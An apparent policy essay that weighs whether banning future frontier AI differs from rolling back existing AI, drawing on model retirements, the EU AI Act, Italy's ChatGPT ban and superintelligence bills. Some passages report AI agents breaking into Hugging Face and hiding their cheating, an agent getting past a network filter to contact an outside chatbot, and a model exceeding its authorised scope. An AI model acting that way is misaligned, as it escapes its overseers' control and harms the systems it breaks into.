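On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model as planned. Some business customers kept it for a few more weeks inside customised chatbots, and software developers could still use it in their own products at the time.

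The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. By the time OpenAI tried again, most users had found the newer models good enough for their work. Users attached to GPT-4o's personality had no real substitute, but they were too few to change OpenAI's mind. A government might find such users harder to ignore, as what happened to the American TikTok law suggests.

### Public agencies that gave up their algorithms

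Governments have often abandoned particular uses of automated decision-making. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Agencies had wanted them for tasks such as detecting welfare fraud, predicting crime and judging which children were at risk of abuse. They usually had more than one reason for stopping. Many decided that a system did not work well enough. Others stopped under pressure from lawsuits, press investigations or protests, often about discrimination or privacy.

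Britain's Home Office used software from 2015 to sort visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. Campaigners sued, claiming this was discriminatory. The Home Office dropped the software in August 2020, before the case came to court, and officials went on deciding applications without it. Australia's "robodebt" scheme averaged welfare recipients' annual income to work out whether they had been overpaid, and then demanded the money back. The government stopped relying on this method in November 2019, after wrongly claiming about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

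These cases count against premise 4, since both systems had been making or shaping decisions for years. But they differ greatly from a rollback of modern AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and some of the 61 systems never got past a trial. The agencies also still had staff who knew how to do the work. An agency that had dismissed its caseworkers and handed their files to an AI agent would find it much harder to go back. Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled systems, so their count does not measure how many similar systems survived.

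Some bans on using AI systems do not last. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block in May, after the head of the school system decided that pupils needed to learn about AI.

### The European Union's prohibited practices

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited eight AI practices in all 27 member states. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and treating them badly in unrelated parts of life as a result. Others include building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, but countries may allow it for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies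 that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Some of these prohibitions were close to preemptive, such as the one on social scoring, which hardly existed in Europe. Others covered products already on the market, including software marketed as detecting call-centre workers' moods. Nobody appears to have counted how many products companies withdrew as a result.

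The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, adds bans on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent or to make child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The ban on intimate images is more clearly a rollback, because "nudify" apps already have many users. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of women on a large scale. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it for a few weeks until its owner promised safeguards. The EU's ban leaves ordinary image generators on the market, so most of their users will lose nothing.

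The Act's prohibitions apply even to systems that were on sale before the prohibitions took effect. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, remain legal but have to meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. These requirements do not apply to systems already on the market when they begin, unless someone later changes a system's design significantly. The Omnibus postponed the start of the requirements to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

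A recruitment program that an employer installs in November 2027 could stay in use for years without meeting the requirements, whereas a similar program launched in January 2028 would have to comply. This gives vendors a reason to sell early. But systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them, and developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the separate rules for those models. The exemption will probably also end sooner for software than it did for refrigerators, because an old refrigerator could run unchanged for twenty years and few companies will leave an AI product without a major update for that long.

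### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary ban on OpenAI processing Italian users' data. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI's collection of personal data to train its models, and it objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train on their data. As with Fable 5, the company went further than the authorities had ordered, shutting off everyone the order covered and many people whose use nobody had complained about.

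In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) treated Italy's ban as a natural experiment. They collected hourly data on the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally. For instance, if output had fallen by 60% in Italy and 10% elsewhere, they would have attributed roughly 50 percentage points of Italy's fall to the ban.

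One study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, although the ban had more than three weeks to run. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed that Italians had turned to tools for getting round the block. The time programmers spent setting up these tools may partly explain the initial drop. If so, output recovered because programmers had got round the ban, and the recovery does not show that they could manage without ChatGPT.

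A fall of half is hard to believe for a product only four months old. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky examined more than 36,000 GitHub users and instead found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly wrote more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both versions suggest that the effects were short-lived, but their size is uncertain, as is their direction for some programmers.

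Italy's order against ChatGPT came closer than the other cases to withdrawing access to AI in general, because ChatGPT was the only chatbot most people knew in early 2023. But the order covered only one company's product, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, still worked in Italy. Italians could also reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in France, which would not have worked if France had banned it too. The mild effects in 2023 are a poor guide to what a ban would do to programmers in 2026, who have had more than three years to build their work around AI.

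### Why nobody can recall published weights

OpenAI and Anthropic could switch off their models because people reached them through servers that the companies or their partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. People can keep copies and run them offline. They can also train the model a little further and publish the result under another name, so a search for the original files would miss it.

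In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then people had shared them widely. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but other people continued to offer the same files. Software of this kind can run nudify apps, so the EU's new ban will have to work mainly against the people who operate the apps.

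Governments can still order websites to remove published models and forbid businesses from using them, and the largest models are difficult to run. The biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips. But the files fit on an ordinary hard drive, and compression makes them smaller, so somebody could keep them until suitable hardware became cheap.

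The case for acting early is much stronger for published weights than it was for lasers or cloning. The Pentagon could have cancelled its laser rifle after fielding it by collecting the rifles, but a government that wants to keep a model's weights from spreading has to act before anyone publishes them.

### Rollbacks without a precedent

Premise 4 is false for individual AI models. Developers retire them routinely, and both the Pentagon and the US export-control authorities have forced withdrawals against a company's wishes. The premise is also false for some uses of AI, especially those that few people wanted or where officials could take back the work.

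No government is known to have withdrawn all generative AI from a country. Claude's military users could switch to other models, visa officials could rely on their own judgement, and Italians could use Bing or get around the block on ChatGPT. A ban on all AI would remove most of these substitutes, so these cases cannot show whether people would accept one.

There is also no precedent for withdrawing every model above a given level of capability. The closest case is the suspension of Fable 5, which removed the most capable model Anthropic had released to the public and left customers with its older ones. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks, and competitors kept selling their best models throughout. To roll back capability across the industry, a government would have to withdraw competitors' models too, and persuade other governments to do the same.

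## Whether a ban on future frontier systems is preemptive

Premise 5 is that restraining AI means rolling it back. Many people who want restraint reply that they would leave today's models in use and only stop companies from building more powerful ones. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes that a ban on superintelligence is "not about AI in general". He considers AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness.

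The reply applies to any future frontier system, meaning a model at least as capable as any built so far. Its steps are as follows.

1. A system that nobody has built has no users.
2. A law can forbid that system and leave existing ones alone.
3. A ban on something that is not in regular use is preemptive.

A ban on future frontier systems would be preemptive, like the blinding laser protocol, which banned one kind of laser while armies kept the others.

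The claim that a law can separate future AI systems from existing ones is doubtful. The laser protocol made that separation by purpose, covering weapons "specifically designed" to blind. AI companies mostly train models to be good at everything, so lawmakers have no comparable purpose to forbid. They have to define the forbidden model by the computing power used to train it, how its abilities compare with people's, or the damage it could do.

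If the argument is sound, premise 5 is false. A preemptive ban on future systems could still fail, however, as the ban on gas shells did.

### Where the proposals draw the line

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which covered only far more capable systems. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

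In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a complete treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Lawmakers followed with bills in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one in Britain on 8 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States on 23 September. ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill and has given a draft to members of both parties in Congress.

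| Proposal | What would stop | What would stay legal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Existing models and work on weaker ones | No leading laboratory paused |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | All other AI | An appeal with no legal force |
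| Treaty draft, November 2025 | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research leading towards superintelligence | Smaller runs, some under monitoring, and current applications that are safe | No government has adopted it |
| Sobel's bill, as ControlAI drafted it | Superintelligence, automated AI research, and work meant to improve certain dangerous skills | Other AI, subject to emergency orders | Introduced without government support |
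| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence permanently, and development of advanced AI until a new department writes rules | Less advanced AI and, according to Casar, products such as ChatGPT | Introduced, with long odds in Congress |
| ControlAI's American draft | Superintelligence | Other AI development, including for defence | With congressional offices |

Neither bill had much chance of passing when introduced. Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The British government declined to back it but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill went to a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill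 to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won back both chambers in November (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

Even some people who fear superintelligence consider a ban too blunt. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praises the sponsors but calls for "a more measured approach". Miotti, by contrast, argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

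### What the American bill would do to ChatGPT

Casar anticipated the objection that his bill would take away something people use. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But ChatGPT is a service whose underlying models change, as they did for users of GPT-4o. Casar's promise could be true even if the government forced OpenAI to withdraw a particular model.

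The bill would pause the development of advanced AI systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that these are systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, where an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A rule against further development would leave finished models running. The pause would begin immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a president who opposed the law would have to build up the department to lift it.

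Other parts of the bill are harder to reconcile with Casar's assurance. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, so OpenAI would need permission to keep selling models it had released years earlier.

The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify their own functions. Some current models have deceived people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Read strictly, the ban would therefore cover models in use now.

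The department would probably not read the ban that strictly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, has the department supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that companies could retrain a model instead of withdrawing it. Few officials would want to switch off a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the department would have the power to do so. The bill therefore combines a preemptive ban on superintelligence with a licensing system for products already on sale.

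The bill's definition of superintelligence also changed during preparation. The summary published on 3 September covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, that day, and a lawyer could have argued that Astra met this definition. The 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

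The later wording is less likely to cover existing models, though neither the summary nor the release specifies whether "human" means an average person or an expert. Leading models already outperform most people on written tests in many subjects. If a court used the average person as the standard, it might find a model already on sale illegal, and the ban would become a rollback. The 2025 statement avoids this by describing superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

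### Dangerous skills in the British draft

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human performance. No system that meets it is known to exist, so the ban is clearly preemptive, and Sobel's supporters can say that it takes away nothing people already have.

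That definition is hard to enforce because nobody can be sure that a model could overpower the police until somebody has built it. The draft therefore also covers four "precursor skills" that might give early warning: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction.

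Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a sentence of up to life in prison. An improvement is "material" if an expert would see a meaningful increase in what the system can do. If a company improved such a skill unintentionally, the courts would presume that its work had carried a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that the company had acted unreasonably.

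These provisions could stop ordinary products. A model that is better at finding software faults for programmers to fix will usually be better at exploiting them too. Companies might be unable to release an improved coding model even if it was far from superintelligent. ControlAI might reply that the draft requires the rules on precautions to be proportionate to the risk. Proportionality would help a small developer more than a leading one, whose next general model would very likely improve at least one of the four skills.

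Existing models could stay in service, because the draft's ban on deployment and operation covers only superintelligence. However, the home secretary could order a company to restrict a system already in use if one of the system's precursor skills was reaching a level that threatened national security, even if the company had broken no rule. The order could last up to six months and be renewed. This rollback power would be much like the one the American government used against Fable 5.

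The draft also prohibits automated AI research, in which AI systems choose research goals or methods without a person approving each stage. Sanders and Casar want to ban this too, and they state in their press release that AI models can already automate research. Where laboratories depend on it, a ban would end an existing practice.

Campaigners define superintelligence in different ways, and Sobel's own definition has varied. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier amendment he proposed, which covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system that threatened only Britain might meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

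### A new technology or the next version?

Even if a law could separate future models from existing ones, one could argue that a future model is not a new technology. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-5 with methods similar to those behind GPT-4 and offered it to the same customers for the same tasks. On this view, people have already adopted the technology, so a ban on its next version would come too late to be preemptive.

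Human cloning is the most favourable comparison for supporters of a ban, because governments banned one use of a technique that breeders went on using for animals. If future AI resembles human cloning, a ban on it would be preemptive no matter how many people use AI today. The comparison works well for a new use, such as putting an AI system in command of nuclear weapons. It works less well for a ceiling on capability. Few people wanted a cloned child in 1997, whereas people who pay for a chatbot today are likely to want a better one, and most would use it for the coding and writing they already do.

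Suppose the fastest car on sale reaches 300 kilometres an hour and the government bans anything faster. A car that reaches 320 would clearly be the next version of an existing technology, but no one would have to give up a car they already own. Around 2000, motorcycle makers informally agreed to a similar limit of about 300 kilometres an hour. Suzuki's Hayabusa had already passed that speed, and people who owned one kept it.

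A ban on the next version is therefore still preemptive in the sense used here, because nobody is yet using what it forbids. But it can meet more resistance than a ban on an untried weapon, whose value nobody knows. Buyers of a popular product have a good idea of what its next version would offer them, and the manufacturer has customers waiting. Very few motorcyclists need to exceed 300 kilometres an hour, so they lost little from that limit. Companies that use AI to write software would lose much more from a limit that held AI at today's level.

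A new drug of a known class falls between these two cases. In the late 1990s Bayer began selling cerivastatin, a statin. Doctors had by then prescribed other statins to lower cholesterol for about a decade. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in 2001 after reports linked it to about fifty deaths from muscle breakdown, a side effect much rarer with other statins. Doctors knew the class well, but they could not tell from that how dangerous the new drug would be.

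Drug regulators forbid the sale of every new drug until its maker has tested it, however closely it resembles an old one, so they do not have to decide whether a new statin is a new technology. The Sanders and Casar bill would treat advanced AI the same way by requiring companies to get approval before releasing each system. Under such a rule, a model that failed would never reach the public, and customers would keep using the previous one.

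The drug comparison works best for the next few generations of AI, because models from one family can differ sharply in the dangers they pose. Miotti recounts in Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, although the company had been selling earlier Claude models for about three years. But drug approval depends on trials that measure a known outcome in thousands of patients. No comparable test can show that a superintelligent system would stay under control, which is one reason ControlAI wants a prohibition rather than a licence.

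In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Philip Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, argues that Britain has regulated powerful technologies "before they fully materialised", and gives its IVF standards as the example. He is wrong about the timing, because clinics had been treating patients for years when Parliament passed its licensing law in 1990. The example better shows that a regulator can license an established technology and still refuse particular new uses of it.

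On any of these comparisons, a ban that applied only to future models would not be a rollback, so Premise 5 is false as a general claim. The comparisons differ on how strongly people would object, and the faster-car comparison suggests they might object nearly as much as if they were losing something they already had.

### How a ceiling goes out of date

A law with the open letter's ceiling of GPT-4 would have been preemptive in March 2023, because no public model was more powerful. The same law would now be a very large rollback. Nearly every leading model exceeds the original GPT-4, and so do some that run on a good laptop. To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to withdraw the models most people use and try to recall published weights, which they cannot fully do.

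A ban on future systems can stop being preemptive before it takes effect, because laws take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act's first prohibitions applied in February 2025. A ceiling set slightly above the best models of 2021 would have been far below the best models of February 2025.

Some of the current proposals already set a limit below models that people use. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

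6 × number of weights × number of tokens

In July 2024, Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text, usually words or parts of words). The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than thirty models above 10^25.

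The American pause would therefore stop companies from making more models of a size that has been on the market since 2023. It would be preemptive for each new model but not for that level of capability. The treaty draft's limit of 10^24 operations is stricter, at about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Companies could keep running safe older models but could not train replacements on the same scale.

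The treaty's limit is low partly because developers keep learning to do more with less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate held, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years. A developer in 2026 could then match the original GPT-4 with roughly 9 × 10^23 operations, just inside the treaty's limit. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

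If nobody enforces a ceiling on capability, new models soon pass it, and a ban at that level becomes a rollback. A ceiling on computing slowly permits more capable models as training methods improve, unless someone lowers it. This is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods.

Legislators can keep a ceiling from becoming a rollback by applying it only to models trained after the law takes effect and letting older ones stay in service. The Montreal Protocol grandfathered refrigerators in the same way. Exempting older models would keep the ban preemptive however long Parliament or Congress took to pass it, but companies could keep selling an old model with known faults while the law prevented them from building a safer one of the same power.

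Sanders used a date differently in March 2026, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can tell whether a data centre is new much more easily than they can tell superintelligence from a very good chatbot, but companies could still train better models in the data centres they already have.

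ControlAI's draft goes out of date more slowly because it forbids improvement in dangerous skills instead of setting a fixed limit. The baseline would be whatever models could do when the law took effect. The draft does not make clear whether a company would break the law by catching up with a rival, which would improve its own model without giving the world a new capability.

A ban that applies only to superintelligence would stay preemptive longest because its threshold is furthest above current models, but nobody knows how far above. If capabilities rise gradually, each new model will seem only slightly better than the last, and regulators may not agree that one has crossed the threshold until many people are using it.

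### Models that companies held back

AI companies have sometimes stopped or delayed a model before release, though no law required it. On 18 August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August.

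On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents in which agents had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

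Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the view that stopping a future model is different from rolling back AI. OpenAI had built the model but never released it to the public, so no customer had to change anything and people could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI bore most of the cost, in lost sales and wasted training. Removing Claude from the Pentagon, by contrast, took seven months and left staff rebuilding their tools.

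Such voluntary restraint is weaker evidence that a legal ceiling would work. OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably follow instructions, which made it a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A ceiling would also forbid a powerful model that behaved perfectly in tests, and its developer would have far more reason to fight the rule. Companies can also end their restraint whenever they choose, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 two months after withholding Mythos.

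The September pause also suggests that an unreleased model can already have users. The pause covered inference (running a finished model) and tool use (letting it operate other software), so it applied to some use of OpenAI's most capable models as well as their training. A company can come to rely on a model before releasing it, so a ban that applied only to public release could arrive after the developer had organised its own research around the system. ControlAI's draft addresses this by forbidding anyone to operate superintelligence as well as to deploy it.

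Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, according to Scripps News. Casar replied to such promises that no other industry bases its safety rules on its own tolerance for risk. His argument is stronger on reliability, but voluntary restraint can help bring about a law, as the Pentagon's 1995 policy on blinding lasers did.

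But the Pentagon spoke for a government that could sign the treaty, whereas OpenAI cannot commit its competitors or China to anything. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would impose the pause at home immediately and direct the government to seek an agreement afterwards.

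## What a ban on future frontier systems would still have to undo

A ban on models that nobody has built takes no product away from the public. But AI companies have already raised money, signed contracts and changed how they work because they expect to build those models. A defender of premise 5 can therefore argue that even a ban on future systems would undo much that already exists.

### Money committed in advance

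OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). The company forecasts that its yearly revenue will grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it will take in $840 billion over the period. OpenAI also plans to spend $262 billion on other things, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion (856 + 262 − 840) for investors to cover. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and by September some were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion.

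Those valuations make little sense unless OpenAI keeps releasing better models. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* reports that new models raised the company's annualised revenue by about 20% in July, and that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data centre business are counting on their OpenAI contracts for future revenue. Fortune (2025) listed a $250 billion agreement with Microsoft and a $38 billion one with Amazon. If a ban stopped OpenAI from building better models, some of its suppliers might never receive the money they expect.

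Supporters of a ban can reply that OpenAI's shares could lose half their value without any hospital or office having to change how it works. The same data centres can also run existing models for customers. Much of the spending is still only planned. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors a compute figure of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. Months before the February figure, Sam Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion in commitments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. These totals may not cover the same years or kinds of spending, but a company that revises its plans by hundreds of billions of dollars within months can probably still change them.

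How much of the loss existing models could offset depends on demand for them. If a ban froze OpenAI's revenue at its 2026 level, the company would take in $180 billion over five years, about a fifth of its forecast. That estimate is too low, because existing models are still gaining customers. The $856 billion covers both training and running models, so if half of it were for training, a ban would also save OpenAI $428 billion, more than its whole expected shortfall. The company might survive by selling its existing models, but at a much lower valuation.

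The reply therefore answers the claim that investment makes people dependent on future models. It does not make a ban politically easier, because shareholders, lenders and suppliers would still lose wealth they already count as theirs. Governments could reduce the loss by letting companies finish data centres already under contract and use them for permitted models, much as the Montreal Protocol made allowance for factories under construction.

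Like the Pentagon's cancellation of its laser rifle, cancelling these plans would not be a rollback. But OpenAI's plan is about 50,000 times the size of the $16.8 million rifle contract.

### Models at work before their release

AI companies use their best models before the public can. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from wide release, it asked 130 of its research staff about working with the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI.

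Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines added to production software that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%.

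Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level below, it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels and none was fully autonomous.

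All these figures come from Anthropic. It calculated the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

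The figures also don't show how much Anthropic would lose without its models. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic could give up AI entirely and keep more than half of its research speed, once its staff had readjusted.

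Internal use counts as deployment, because a laboratory's own engineers are among the people meant to use its models. Mythos Preview was already deployed inside Anthropic while the public still had no access to it. A fully preemptive ban therefore has to apply before training, or at least before anyone at the company starts using the model for work.

Supporters of a ban can answer that a limit on future training would leave laboratories with the models they already use. Much of what those models do is help build the next model, and a laboratory that is forbidden to build it no longer needs the help. This is a good answer, with two exceptions. First, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in one week of July 2026, and most supporters of a ban would want that work to continue. Second, the British and American bills would ban automated AI research, which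 would be a rollback if Claude really leads a quarter of Anthropic's research.

### A ceiling that has to fall

A limit on training computation has to fall over time to hold capability steady, because training methods keep improving. Suppose a law sets a ceiling of 10^26 operations, and the computation needed for any given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a developer could use 10^26 operations to build a system that would have needed 9 × 10^26 at the start. To keep capability where it was, legislators would have to lower the ceiling to a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10^25, which is just over half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training run.

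The result depends heavily on the rate. The threefold figure comes from research by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimated that computing needs halve every 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI has also estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, but that estimate is very uncertain because leading companies rarely publish how much computing they use.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Original computing that 10^26 operations would match after two years | Ceiling needed to hold capability steady |
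|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 2.8 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

After two years, the ceiling would still be above the compute used to train GPT-4 if it fell at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest it would be below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A training run that a company had carried out legally two years earlier could then be a crime, even if the company had never been near the frontier.

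A lower ceiling is not a rollback, because it withdraws no finished model. Nor does it reduce what developers can build if they use the latest methods. With 1.1 × 10^25 operations, they could match what once took 10^26, at roughly a ninth of the cost if computing prices stayed the same. Developers would lose out if they used older methods or worked in fields where efficiency has improved more slowly.

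Several proposals allow regulators to lower the limit over time. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would let an international agency do so to compensate for better algorithms. The treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) gives a similar power to a technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China. But lowering the limit cannot work indefinitely, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. The draft exempts groups with the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips or fewer. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the exemption would have to shrink to fewer than two chips after two years to give the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is a further reason they propose restricting research.

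### What the treaty draft would require of chip owners and researchers

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many companies and universities but few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely. Anyone transferring chips would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval.

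Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Companies could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, and Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slower cables, which are enough for running a model but not for training one. A facility would have to switch off its AI hardware if inspectors could not confirm that it was complying. Secure monitoring devices built into chips could be two to five years away, so the checks would at first depend heavily on having enough inspectors on site. If too few inspectors were ready in time, customers could lose a service that the treaty was supposed to protect.

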